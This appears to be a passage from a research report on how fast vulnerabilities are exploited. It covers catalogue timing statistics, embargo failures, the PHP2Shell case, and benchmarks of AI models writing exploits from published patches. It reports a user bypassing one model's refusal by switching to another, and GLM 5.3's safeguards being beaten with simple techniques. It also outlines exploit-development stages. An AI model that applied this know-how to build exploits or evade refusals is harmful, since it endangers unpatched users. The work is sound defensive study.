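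Measured this way, the time to attack has not shortened. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the CVE record, and that share also showed no trend.

Mayoral-Vilches reached a very different result from nearly the same listings. He used the EU's vulnerability database and again measured the time from publication to listing, but with no limit on follow-up. Of the 1,632 entries, 1,628 also appear in CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, whereas Lbath and colleagues found a median of no more than 5 days for 2022. The results probably differ because CISA went on listing flaws from 2022 long after their first 90 days, while flaws from later years have had less time to be listed that late.

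Mayoral-Vilches considers the collapse real because it appears both in the EU data and in the Zero Day Clock, which date attacks differently. He does not attribute it to AI, since most of it came before AI agents could do this kind of work. He cautions that the catalogues started late and contain only attacked flaws, and he bases no claims on the years before CISA's catalogue existed. But agreement between the two series can't rule out truncation, because neither has a fixed follow-up period and dating attacks differently doesn't correct for that.

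The 90-day limit can also keep the median from reflecting faster attacks. If attackers who used to take six months started taking a week, their attacks would enter the 90-day count for the first time. The number of early attacks would rise, but the median within the count might hardly change.

VulnCheck's counts show no such rise. Garrity found that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were known to have been exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The earlier figures must also cover half-years, because about 256 flaws in the whole of 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of disclosure. Since early attacks did not become more common, the drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days probably comes from flaws that attackers first exploited after more than a month. Rapid7, however, found that the number of newly disclosed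 severe flaws with confirmed exploitation doubled to 146 in 2025. Its figures cover a narrower set of flaws and stop before 2026, when AI models improved most at this work.

VulnCheck also tracks the share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of the CVE record. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29.0% in 2025. It fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, or about 116 flaws, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. If VulnCheck used its own listing dates for these figures, as its published code does, the true shares are higher in every year.

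Public exploit code hasn't been appearing sooner either. Lbath and colleagues dated it using Exploit-DB, repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. The median delay after the CVE record was 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 days in 2026. The people who publish exploits may have had trouble keeping up, since the number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026. These figures don't include exploits that attackers write with AI models and keep private.

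The choice of data also greatly affects the measured delay. For attacked vulnerabilities whose first recorded proof of concept came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median delay of 610 days. They set no time limit, and their records come only from Exploit-DB and Telegram posts, so an exploit published earlier elsewhere would not count. The three medians of 2, 5 and 610 days therefore do not show that exploit authors have become slower.

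### Attacks that the catalogues miss

The trend in the catalogues could be flat because the fast attacks aren't in them. Lbath and colleagues write that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or may use it in ways the catalogues don't capture, and that the records can't yet show which is true.

The catalogues miss many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on them using 61 of that period's newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Its catalogue also lacked two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that VulnCheck saw attackers use to steal login credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws in the same half-year, against 82 on CISA's list, while VulnCheck counts 495. Both companies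 sell vulnerability intelligence, which gives them a reason to stress what CISA misses, but that incentive does not easily account for the attacks VulnCheck saw on its own machines.

An incomplete list of attacks can still show a trend. If CISA listed one exploited flaw in six every year and chose them in the same way, the median time to exploitation in its list would fall when attackers sped up. The median would stay level only if the list omitted more and more of the fast attacks. VulnCheck's much broader catalogue is a partial check on this, and it shows no growth in attacks on or before the day of disclosure or within the first month. CISA is therefore unlikely to have missed a wave of fast, widespread attacks.

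Catalogues omit attacks that nobody detects, such as an intelligence agency using an exploit against three companies without being caught. Zero Day Clock notes that private and state-owned exploits may exist before any public trace of them. A sensor won't detect an exploit that its owner saves for selected targets. Comparing catalogues therefore can't show whether such attacks have become faster.

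The delay in listing can also hide changes in how quickly attackers work. Suppose CISA needs two days to confirm an attack and list the flaw. It would then list a flaw attacked three days after disclosure on day 5, and one attacked three hours after disclosure on day 2. Both fall within the range of 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues found for ordinary years. Attackers could therefore have cut the time they need from days to hours without a visible break in the series.

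The series also ends early for judging the effect of AI. Lbath and colleagues report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026 and developed working browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. The newest CVE records in their timing data are from mid-July, and VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, so attackers who began using GLM 5.3 in August could not have affected most of the evidence for a flat trend.

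The reported fall in the time to exploit may well be real before 2022. Mandiant's average, which doesn't depend on catalogue listings, also fell between 2018 and 2022, although zero-days and changes in the choice of vulnerabilities affect it too. The catalogues can't show how large the fall was, because they hardly existed when the early attacks happened. From 2022 to the middle of 2026, the best-controlled public measurement shows that the time to a listed attack did not shorten further. This is good evidence against a recent collapse from weeks to zero, but weak evidence against a change from days to hours.

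About a quarter of the flaws that CISA lists within 90 days appear on its list no later than the date of their CVE record. Attackers already had a working exploit for each of these flaws before the usual period between disclosure and patching could begin.

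## Attacks that begin before a patch exists

Someone who exploits a flaw before it is public may have found it and kept it secret, bought the exploit from someone who did, or learned of the flaw from a leaked confidential report. The attacker may also have found it independently while the maintainer was working on a fix. The date of such an attack is a poor measure of how quickly anyone wrote the exploit, because it depends mostly on who knew about the flaw and how long they avoided notice.

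### Secret exploits and when defenders notice them

The NSA used its EternalBlue exploit for more than five years before losing control of it, so writing it a month faster would have gained the agency almost nothing. Governments that lack the staff to write exploits can buy them from commercial surveillance vendors, companies that develop hacking tools for state customers.

A capable group can exploit several undisclosed flaws at once. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes one attacker using undisclosed flaws in both companies' products. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays in its victims' networks for a long time.) Amazon noticed because someone tried the Citrix flaw on one of its honeypots before the flaw was public. If the attacker had avoided the honeypot, the attacks might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

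Suppose two attackers each write an exploit in three days. The first attacks thousands of machines and is noticed after a week, while the second attacks three embassies and is noticed after a year. If both vendors release a patch on the day of detection, the times to exploit are minus 7 and minus 365 days, although the exploits took equally long to write. Better detection would also make attackers appear to have slowed down. If investigators had noticed the second attack after a month, its time to exploit would have been minus 30 days.

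Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers to measure how long these attacks last. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary of the study. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold.

Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the study could only find attacks that left traces on those computers. But the surge after disclosure suggests that attackers with a secret exploit use it sparingly, having little reason to hurry when they have 312 days of undisturbed use. It also suggests that most victims are attacked only after disclosure, when other attackers start using the exploit.

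Software remains exposed after someone detects an attack, because someone still has to write a patch. Jibunoh and colleagues (2026), cited by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that a flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack on it. The mean is 34 days, so a minority of flaws must take far longer. The 59 cases in which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation before evidence of a patch show a similar skew. The patch followed within a week for 27 of them and within 30 days for 49, but three took more than 90 days and the slowest took 489.

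In the five cases dated by direct observation, such as a honeypot detecting an attack, the median wait for a patch was 22.7 days, compared with 7.6 days for all 59 cases. Five cases are too few to rely on, but the difference is consistent with catalogue dates being late.

If secret attacks still last anywhere near 312 days, writing the patch instantly would remove only a small part of the danger to the first victims. Detecting the attacks earlier, or finding the flaw before the attacker does, would protect them more.

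### Google's yearly counts

Google counted 100 zero-days that attackers are known to have used in 2023, a record, then 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). Over the same three years, Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 5 days to minus 7. A growing number of zero-days therefore probably did not cause that drop, although their share of the flaws in Mandiant's data could still have risen.

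Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 were in products that organisations buy, such as networking devices and virtualisation platforms. About half of those 43 were in security and networking appliances, which include firewalls and remote-access gateways. These devices attract attackers partly because they face the internet. They also usually can't run the software that monitors office computers for intrusions, so an attacker who gets into one may stay for a long time. Operating systems accounted for 44% of the 90, and zero-days in mobile devices rose from nine to fifteen.

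For the first time since Google began keeping track, commercial surveillance vendors were behind more of the attributed zero-days than traditional state espionage groups. Among the state groups, those Google links to China remained the most active, and they often targeted appliances to keep long-term access to a network. The vendors' lead matters because their customers can buy exploits without having researchers of their own. However, the count covers only attacks that Google could attribute, and vendors may look more active than careful intelligence services because their products are caught more often.

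These counts include only detected zero-days, so the drop from 100 to 78 could mean that attackers used fewer or that defenders missed more.

AI might reduce the number of flaws that attackers can exploit before a patch exists, by helping software companies find them before attackers do. Mosk compared 13 large US firms to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the US firms disclosed it fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, and by about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere.

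Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the firms with access also more than doubled their disclosures, while the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. If a company used to disclose 100 flaws, one of them already under attack, and now discloses 250, still with one under attack, the share falls by 60% but attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Mosk plausibly takes the result as a sign that the model uncovers flaws that attackers had not yet found. If so, the number of zero-days should later fall too, not only their share.

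### Finding a flaw from a rumour

Maintainers call the period of secrecy before a patch an embargo. Outsiders may still learn that something is wrong, for instance because a maintainer goes quiet or schedules an unusual release. That used to be fairly harmless, because they would still have to find the flaw somewhere in a large program.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, reported in August 2026 that it was no longer safe to discuss security fixes in public before releasing them. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OCaml developers had shared a security fix in public for discussion. This discussion normally takes a few days, and the release follows in a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the fix being shared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that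 tested for that kind of flaw.

Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself. His AI agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, but this did not delay him, because he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which did it.

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than the experiment, because automated scanners send suspicious requests to public websites all day and some would have arrived anyway. But Madhavapeddy already knew the answer when running the experiment, and could easily have given the agent a better hint than a real rumour would contain. The experiment still shows that an agent can turn a rough description into an exploit, a step that embargoes rely on being difficult.

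More people are also searching the same code. In a Hacker News comment that Willison quotes, the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, wrote that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. Roughly three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks, so rclone releases its patches before it has the numbers.

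That delay also creates false zero-days in the statistics. If rclone patches a flaw on the 1st, attackers exploit it on the 10th and the CVE record appears on the 25th, the time to exploit measured from the CVE record is minus 15 days. The patch had already been available for nine days when the attackers exploited the flaw.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers patched two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the flaws affect versions going back to 5.4, so they had existed for more than a decade.

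The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a developer saw the first signs of it while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to attack it. The security team worked out several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. The team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, calls this "a structural failure".

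Three groups of AI-assisted researchers then reported the same flaw within 13 days. The security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, while auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaw independently on 19 August using several AI models. It had a working attack on one major website system the next day and on another the day after, and it reported to PHP on 24 August.

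This is a striking case of rediscovery, but it doesn't show how often rediscovery happens. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, and people who use similar models to search the same code in the same month are likely to find similar vulnerabilities. Attackers with comparable models would have the same advantage in finding them, though.

The patch came 71 days after the first report. The foundation says fixing the flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August, but according to Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports and started on a coordinated fix only on 21 September. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted to keep everything secret until the patches were ready because current models can produce an exploit very quickly once a flaw is known.

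On the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The forum user responsible did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation also accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of breaking the embargo. PHP announced the coming patches that evening and brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working and deleted it, but copies spread.

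Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its honeypots on 17 October, three days before the leak and four before the patch. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service. Amazon's researchers could not tell how the attacker knew about the flaws, though a private leak or independent rediscovery would explain it. The next attempts they saw began at about 2 a.m. GMT on 21 October, 12 hours before the patch and 11 hours after the CVE numbers first circulated. It was unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

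Attempted attacks increased after disclosure, much as they had in Bilge and Dumitras's data. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

Almost none of the attempts succeeded at first. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no break-in by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A day later, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cited dozens of experts who had seen no successful attacks either, and who said that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but retracted the claim.

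GreyNoise runs sensors across the internet, and its live record, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), dates the first confirmed successful attack on one of its own vulnerable machines to 28 October. By that evening, GreyNoise had logged 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one attacker. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

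The time to exploit for this one pair of flaws, counted from the patch, depends on what an analyst accepts as an attack:

| Event taken as the first attack | Date | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's honeypots | 17 October | −4 days |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | 21 October | −5 hours |
| CISA's catalogue listing | 26 October | 5 days |
| First confirmed success on GreyNoise's sensors | 28 October | 7 days |

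An average that includes the 17 October attempt would treat PHP2Shell as a zero-day, although nobody has shown that an attack before the patch worked. Wiz, which understood the flaw, had a working attack in a day. Outsiders who started from a rumour and a video seem to have needed about a week, and by then they also had the patch to study. The case supports Madhavapeddy's warning about how soon attempts begin, but it doesn't show that a rumour alone was enough to build a working attack.

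OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The public dates are consistent with this, since the first known attempt to exploit them came 67 days after the first report. But the dates can't rule out that an attacker had already used the flaws undetected for years.

### Embargoes when rediscovery is common

An embargo relies on no attacker finding the flaw before the patch is ready. If outsiders rediscover a fraction *r* of secret flaws per year at a steady rate, the chance that they find a given flaw during an embargo of *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365). At the older estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance is about 1.4% for a 90-day embargo. A maintainer with 50 flaws under 90-day embargoes would expect fewer than one to be rediscovered.

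Nobody has published a current rediscovery rate. If it were 50% a year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be about 16%, and the same maintainer should expect eight rediscoveries. Cutting the embargo to 30 days would lower the chance to 5.5%. Some of those finders would report the flaw, as all three did with PHP, but each additional finder might leak it.

This arithmetic is the argument for the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November, but it leaves out the time needed to produce a patch. A strict 30-day limit, counted from Calif's report, would have made the PHP flaws public on 10 September, 41 days before the patch was ready. But a deadline might have forced the security team to choose a fix sooner. The team had been comparing options since 2024 and is now changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

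Some maintainers would give up embargoes altogether. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, describes how the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used program for reading structured documents, rejected them in 2025. The maintainer's complaint was about labour, because companies depended on the software but did little to support it. Publishing every report immediately ends the risk of a leak, but if agents can work from a rough description, a full report would give attackers an even better start while users have no patch to install.

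Madhavapeddy's proposals, as listed by a reader of Schneier's blog, include writing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and "virtual patching", in which a company that relays a website's traffic blocks malicious requests before they reach the unpatched server. Working in private would have avoided the hint in OCaml's public discussion, but PHP's developers worked in private and the news still leaked. Virtual patching looks more promising for websites because it doesn't depend on each owner updating. However, it can't protect software whose traffic doesn't pass through such a company, and the filter has to recognise every form of the attack. Madhavapeddy also asked for access to the strongest models for small projects, whose maintainers otherwise have to defend their code with weaker tools than large firms have.

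Defenders can act on a warning even when it contains no details. After the PHP announcement, French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patch. This protected them completely but left them without a website, and few organisations could do that for every serious flaw.

Warning only some organisations in advance is difficult because someone has to choose them and they all have to keep the secret. In an exchange with the account corsac, the account gregkh, which posts from the Linux kernel project's social media server, doubts that anyone can still coordinate vulnerabilities in secret and asks who should get early notice. For a program that runs most of the web, a list long enough to protect its users would include thousands of organisations, and one careless member could end the embargo.

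## Turning a published fix into a working exploit

A published patch shows where the maintainer changed the program, which saves an attacker most of the search for the flaw. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working exploit, which gave users time to update. In tests during 2026, AI models did this for Firefox and Windows in hours, at one or two thousand dollars per exploit.

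### What a patch reveals

A security patch often changes only a few lines in a program of millions. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, which security researchers call patch diffing. Each difference is a clue to the mistake it corrects. For example, if the new version rejects messages longer than the space set aside for them, the old version presumably accepted them and wrote past the end of that space.

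Comparing the patched and unpatched versions is easiest for open-source software, where the attacker can read the change directly. When a vendor distributes only the compiled program, the attacker must first reconstruct readable code from it. The reconstructed code lacks the variable names, types and structure that make source code easier to follow (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*).

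Four pieces of work remain:

1. Locate the flaw. An update may mix one security fix with hundreds of ordinary changes. The attacker has to pick out the right change and work out what was wrong with the old code. This is almost entirely reasoning.
2. Trigger it. The attacker needs an input that reaches the faulty code and makes it fail. Reasoning narrows down the candidates, and a test run shows whether one works.
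3. Gain control reliably. A crash only stops the program. Getting from a crash to control means planning a way past several defences, which is reasoning, and then running the exploit many times, because the program's memory is arranged differently on each run.
4. Adapt the exploit to real systems. Targets run different versions with different settings and security products. This is mostly testing, and the attacker needs either copies of those systems or a willingness to experiment on victims.

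Attackers can usually test on their own machines, in seconds or minutes, whether an exploit crashes the program or gives them control of it. An AI model can therefore try a guess, read the result and try again without waiting for anyone. Testing on real targets is slower and riskier, because any failure may alert the owner.

People use the word "exploit" for results of very different value. A triggered crash proves that someone has found the flaw and can reach it on demand, but an attacker who can only crash a browser gains almost nothing. A laboratory exploit takes control of the program under conditions the tester chose, such as a known version, some defences switched off and unlimited attempts. An exploit that is usable in attacks has to work on machines its author has never seen, with their defences on. It may get only one attempt, which is why *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*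 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes stability as critical for exploits that people buy and sell. Even then, the attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### How long experts took

The usual human baseline comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that wrote them. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write an exploit.

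The sample is a poor guide to exploit writing in general. It comes from one group of specialists who chose their own targets, and it includes only exploits they completed, so flaws they gave up on don't raise the median. The group also worked on zero-days it had found itself, so it had no patch to read and didn't need one. Software makers have since added defences that make the same work harder.

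The 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from the same records. It covers only flaws that other people found and made public. It leaves out any rediscoveries that were kept secret, so the true rate was probably higher.

The available figures for n-days mostly measure elapsed time rather than working time. Xiao and colleagues cite Mandiant's 2020 analysis, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. For some of these, the attackers may have spent only a few days of that time working on the exploit.

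### Automation before 2026

Researchers automated part of the path from patch to exploit long before language models. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a tool that compared a program before and after a patch, found the checks the patch had added, and calculated an input that would fail them, which the old version might mishandle. The tool produced such inputs for five Microsoft programs within minutes. Brumley and colleagues warned that staggered updates were dangerous, because an attacker who received a patch early could attack people still waiting for it.

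They counted an input as an exploit if it made the old program behave unsafely, whether or not it gave an attacker control. The method also suited only flaws that a patch fixes by adding a check. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most automation from before machine learning as similarly narrow. The tools were precise, but each targeted one kind of flaw and rarely worked on others.

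Language models can try to exploit any flaw that someone can describe to them. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a terminal, web search and the CVE descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities in websites, container software and Python packages. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%).

The drop from 13 to one suggests that GPT-4 could exploit a flaw it had been told about but could rarely find one itself. Many of the flaws were also in web software, which an attacker can exploit with a well-chosen request, without having to defeat a browser's memory defences. Defeating those defences was still hard for AI in early 2026. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for Firefox flaws, and that hundreds of attempts costing about $4,000 produced two exploits.

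### From a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a much stricter definition of success than Brumley's earlier work. It tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable source code, the patch and a short description. It had up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, and V8's normal defences were switched on.

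A program, with no human or AI judge, checked for 16 capabilities. They run from reaching the patched code, through triggering the flaw and controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, to controlling memory outside it and finally running the attacker's own code. (The sandbox confines a webpage's JavaScript objects to one region of memory.)

The eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but none ran its own code in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws without human help. Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they include runs in which the test program reminded the model of its remaining budget. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

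Mythos Preview's exploit for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 was also more reliable than the ones people had published. It worked almost every time, while the published exploits worked only some of the time. It used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's other author, had once discussed with someone who had written an earlier exploit. They had dismissed the plan as too complex.

ExploitBench results often appear as a single score, the percentage of attack goals that a model achieves. Mosk reports 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best public model at the time. These scores make the models look closer than they are. Five of the 16 capabilities involve reaching and triggering a flaw, and another four involve control inside the sandbox. If all 16 count equally, a model that showed only those nine for every flaw would score 56 without ever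 escaping the sandbox.

Scores well above 56 are easier to interpret because no model can reach them without escaping the sandbox. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 78, according to Tabbit's summary of a VentureBeat article. A model that scores 78 must have shown at least about half of the capabilities outside the sandbox, even if it showed every one inside.

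*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more software but makes the task easier. Its 898 tasks include flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs, and the model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%) and Opus 4.6 in 15 (2%). Mythos Preview also took control in another 69 tasks through a different flaw from the one assigned. Turning the defences on cut the success rates substantially.

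### Claude Mythos Preview and real patches

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how soon after a patch an exploit could be ready, which neither benchmark measures. They used 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, they gave six Claude models the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access or human help, and each had three attempts per flaw.

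Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 crashes within 40 minutes. It turned eight of them into exploits that could read a secret file that JavaScript should never reach. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were done within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but exploited only two, so the two models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in triggering them.

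The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. They apply to an attacker who can run several attempts at once, but a typical attempt would take longer or fail. In a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws on all 50 attempts.

Two parts of a real attack were missing. The models received only changes already identified as security fixes, so they didn't have to pick those out from ordinary changes. They also attacked the JavaScript engine on its own. In the full browser, an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get past the barriers that confine such an exploit.

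Mozilla publishes its fixes in Firefox's source code before it releases the version that contains them. For these 18 fixes, the median wait was 19 days. If Mythos Preview had started its first exploit on the day the fix became public, it would have finished 18 days before users could install the fixed version.

An attack during that wait would count as a zero-day, even though the attacker worked from a published fix. Faster exploit writing could therefore push an average such as Mandiant's further below zero without anyone discovering a new flaw.

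Xiao and colleagues then repeated the test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and the model had produced all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total.

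It also wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of the public models wrote any. An attacker could use these exploits only if they could already run programs on the machine.

Each exploit cost about $2,000, about the same as each of Opus 4.6's two earlier Firefox exploits, but the target was harder. Cheng and colleagues say that the best models of February 2026 could barely write exploits even with most defences disabled.

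Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. An administrator who uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait is relying on a judgement about the effort a human attacker would need. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that all eight exploits would have been finished before any of those computers received the update.

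### GLM 5.3

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available in six to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM 5.3 about three months after that prediction.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) repeats their counts, in which GLM 5.3 wrote a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be chance.

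A 12% success rate limits an attacker less than it might seem, because the attacker can see which attempts worked and discard the rest. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time. In practice, some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one help less than this calculation suggests.

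GLM 5.3 scores 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM 5.2, according to Tabbit. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole improvement to further training of the same base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice on security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai expected the practice to make the model better at finding flaws, but the model also got better at exploiting them, and faster than the company expected.

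GLM 5.3 does have safeguards against misuse. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques.

The research organisation Epoch AI ran the most realistic test of the model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM 5.3 to attack each of six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only what was public on the day of release. An attack succeeded if a webpage read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

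Unlike Anthropic's test, this one targeted the whole browser and required the model to find the useful fixes among all of Mozilla's recent changes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, notes that Mozilla describes security fixes in its source code as ordinary improvements. GLM 5.3 received one opening instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, and then chose the flaws and the order of attack itself. It succeeded against all six releases, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each release cost about $1,000 to attack.

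| Test | What the model started with | Successes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | V8 source code and the patch | 18 of 41 flaws | Up to 300 turns | – |
| *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview | Source code and a triggering input, defences off | 157 of 898 tasks | Up to 2 hours each | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine, Mythos Preview | A known security fix | 8 exploits from 18 fixes | About 12 hours for all 8 | – |
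| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel, Mythos Preview | Compiled files and the advisory | 8 exploits from 21 patches | Hours | $15,700 in total |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox, GLM 5.3 | All public changes up to release day | 6 of 6 releases | 12 to 48 hours | About $1,000 per release |

Six successes out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because the releases came out within six weeks and shared most of their code, so an approach that worked on one was likely to work on the next. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. An attacker would have to pay some of that before the first success, but could reuse the work in later attacks.

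They spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the same model assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Both results can be right if Anthropic's test began with a known flaw, as ExploitBench does, while Epoch AI's model had to find its own way into an up-to-date browser. The price of one successful exploit is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a chosen target.

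None of these tests involved adapting an exploit to many different real systems. That step is easy for Firefox, because it updates itself and most users run one of a few versions, but web servers vary more. GLM 5.3 was already available to anyone when the PHP2Shell flaws became public, yet outsiders seem to have needed about a week to build a working attack.

The patches alone were not enough for Epoch AI's latest attacks either. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used a published fix to gain control of memory inside Firefox, but the browser's other protections kept it away from the file. All the attacks on the most recent versions used a second, unpublished flaw to get past those protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it. The researchers expect this to make further attacks from published fixes harder.

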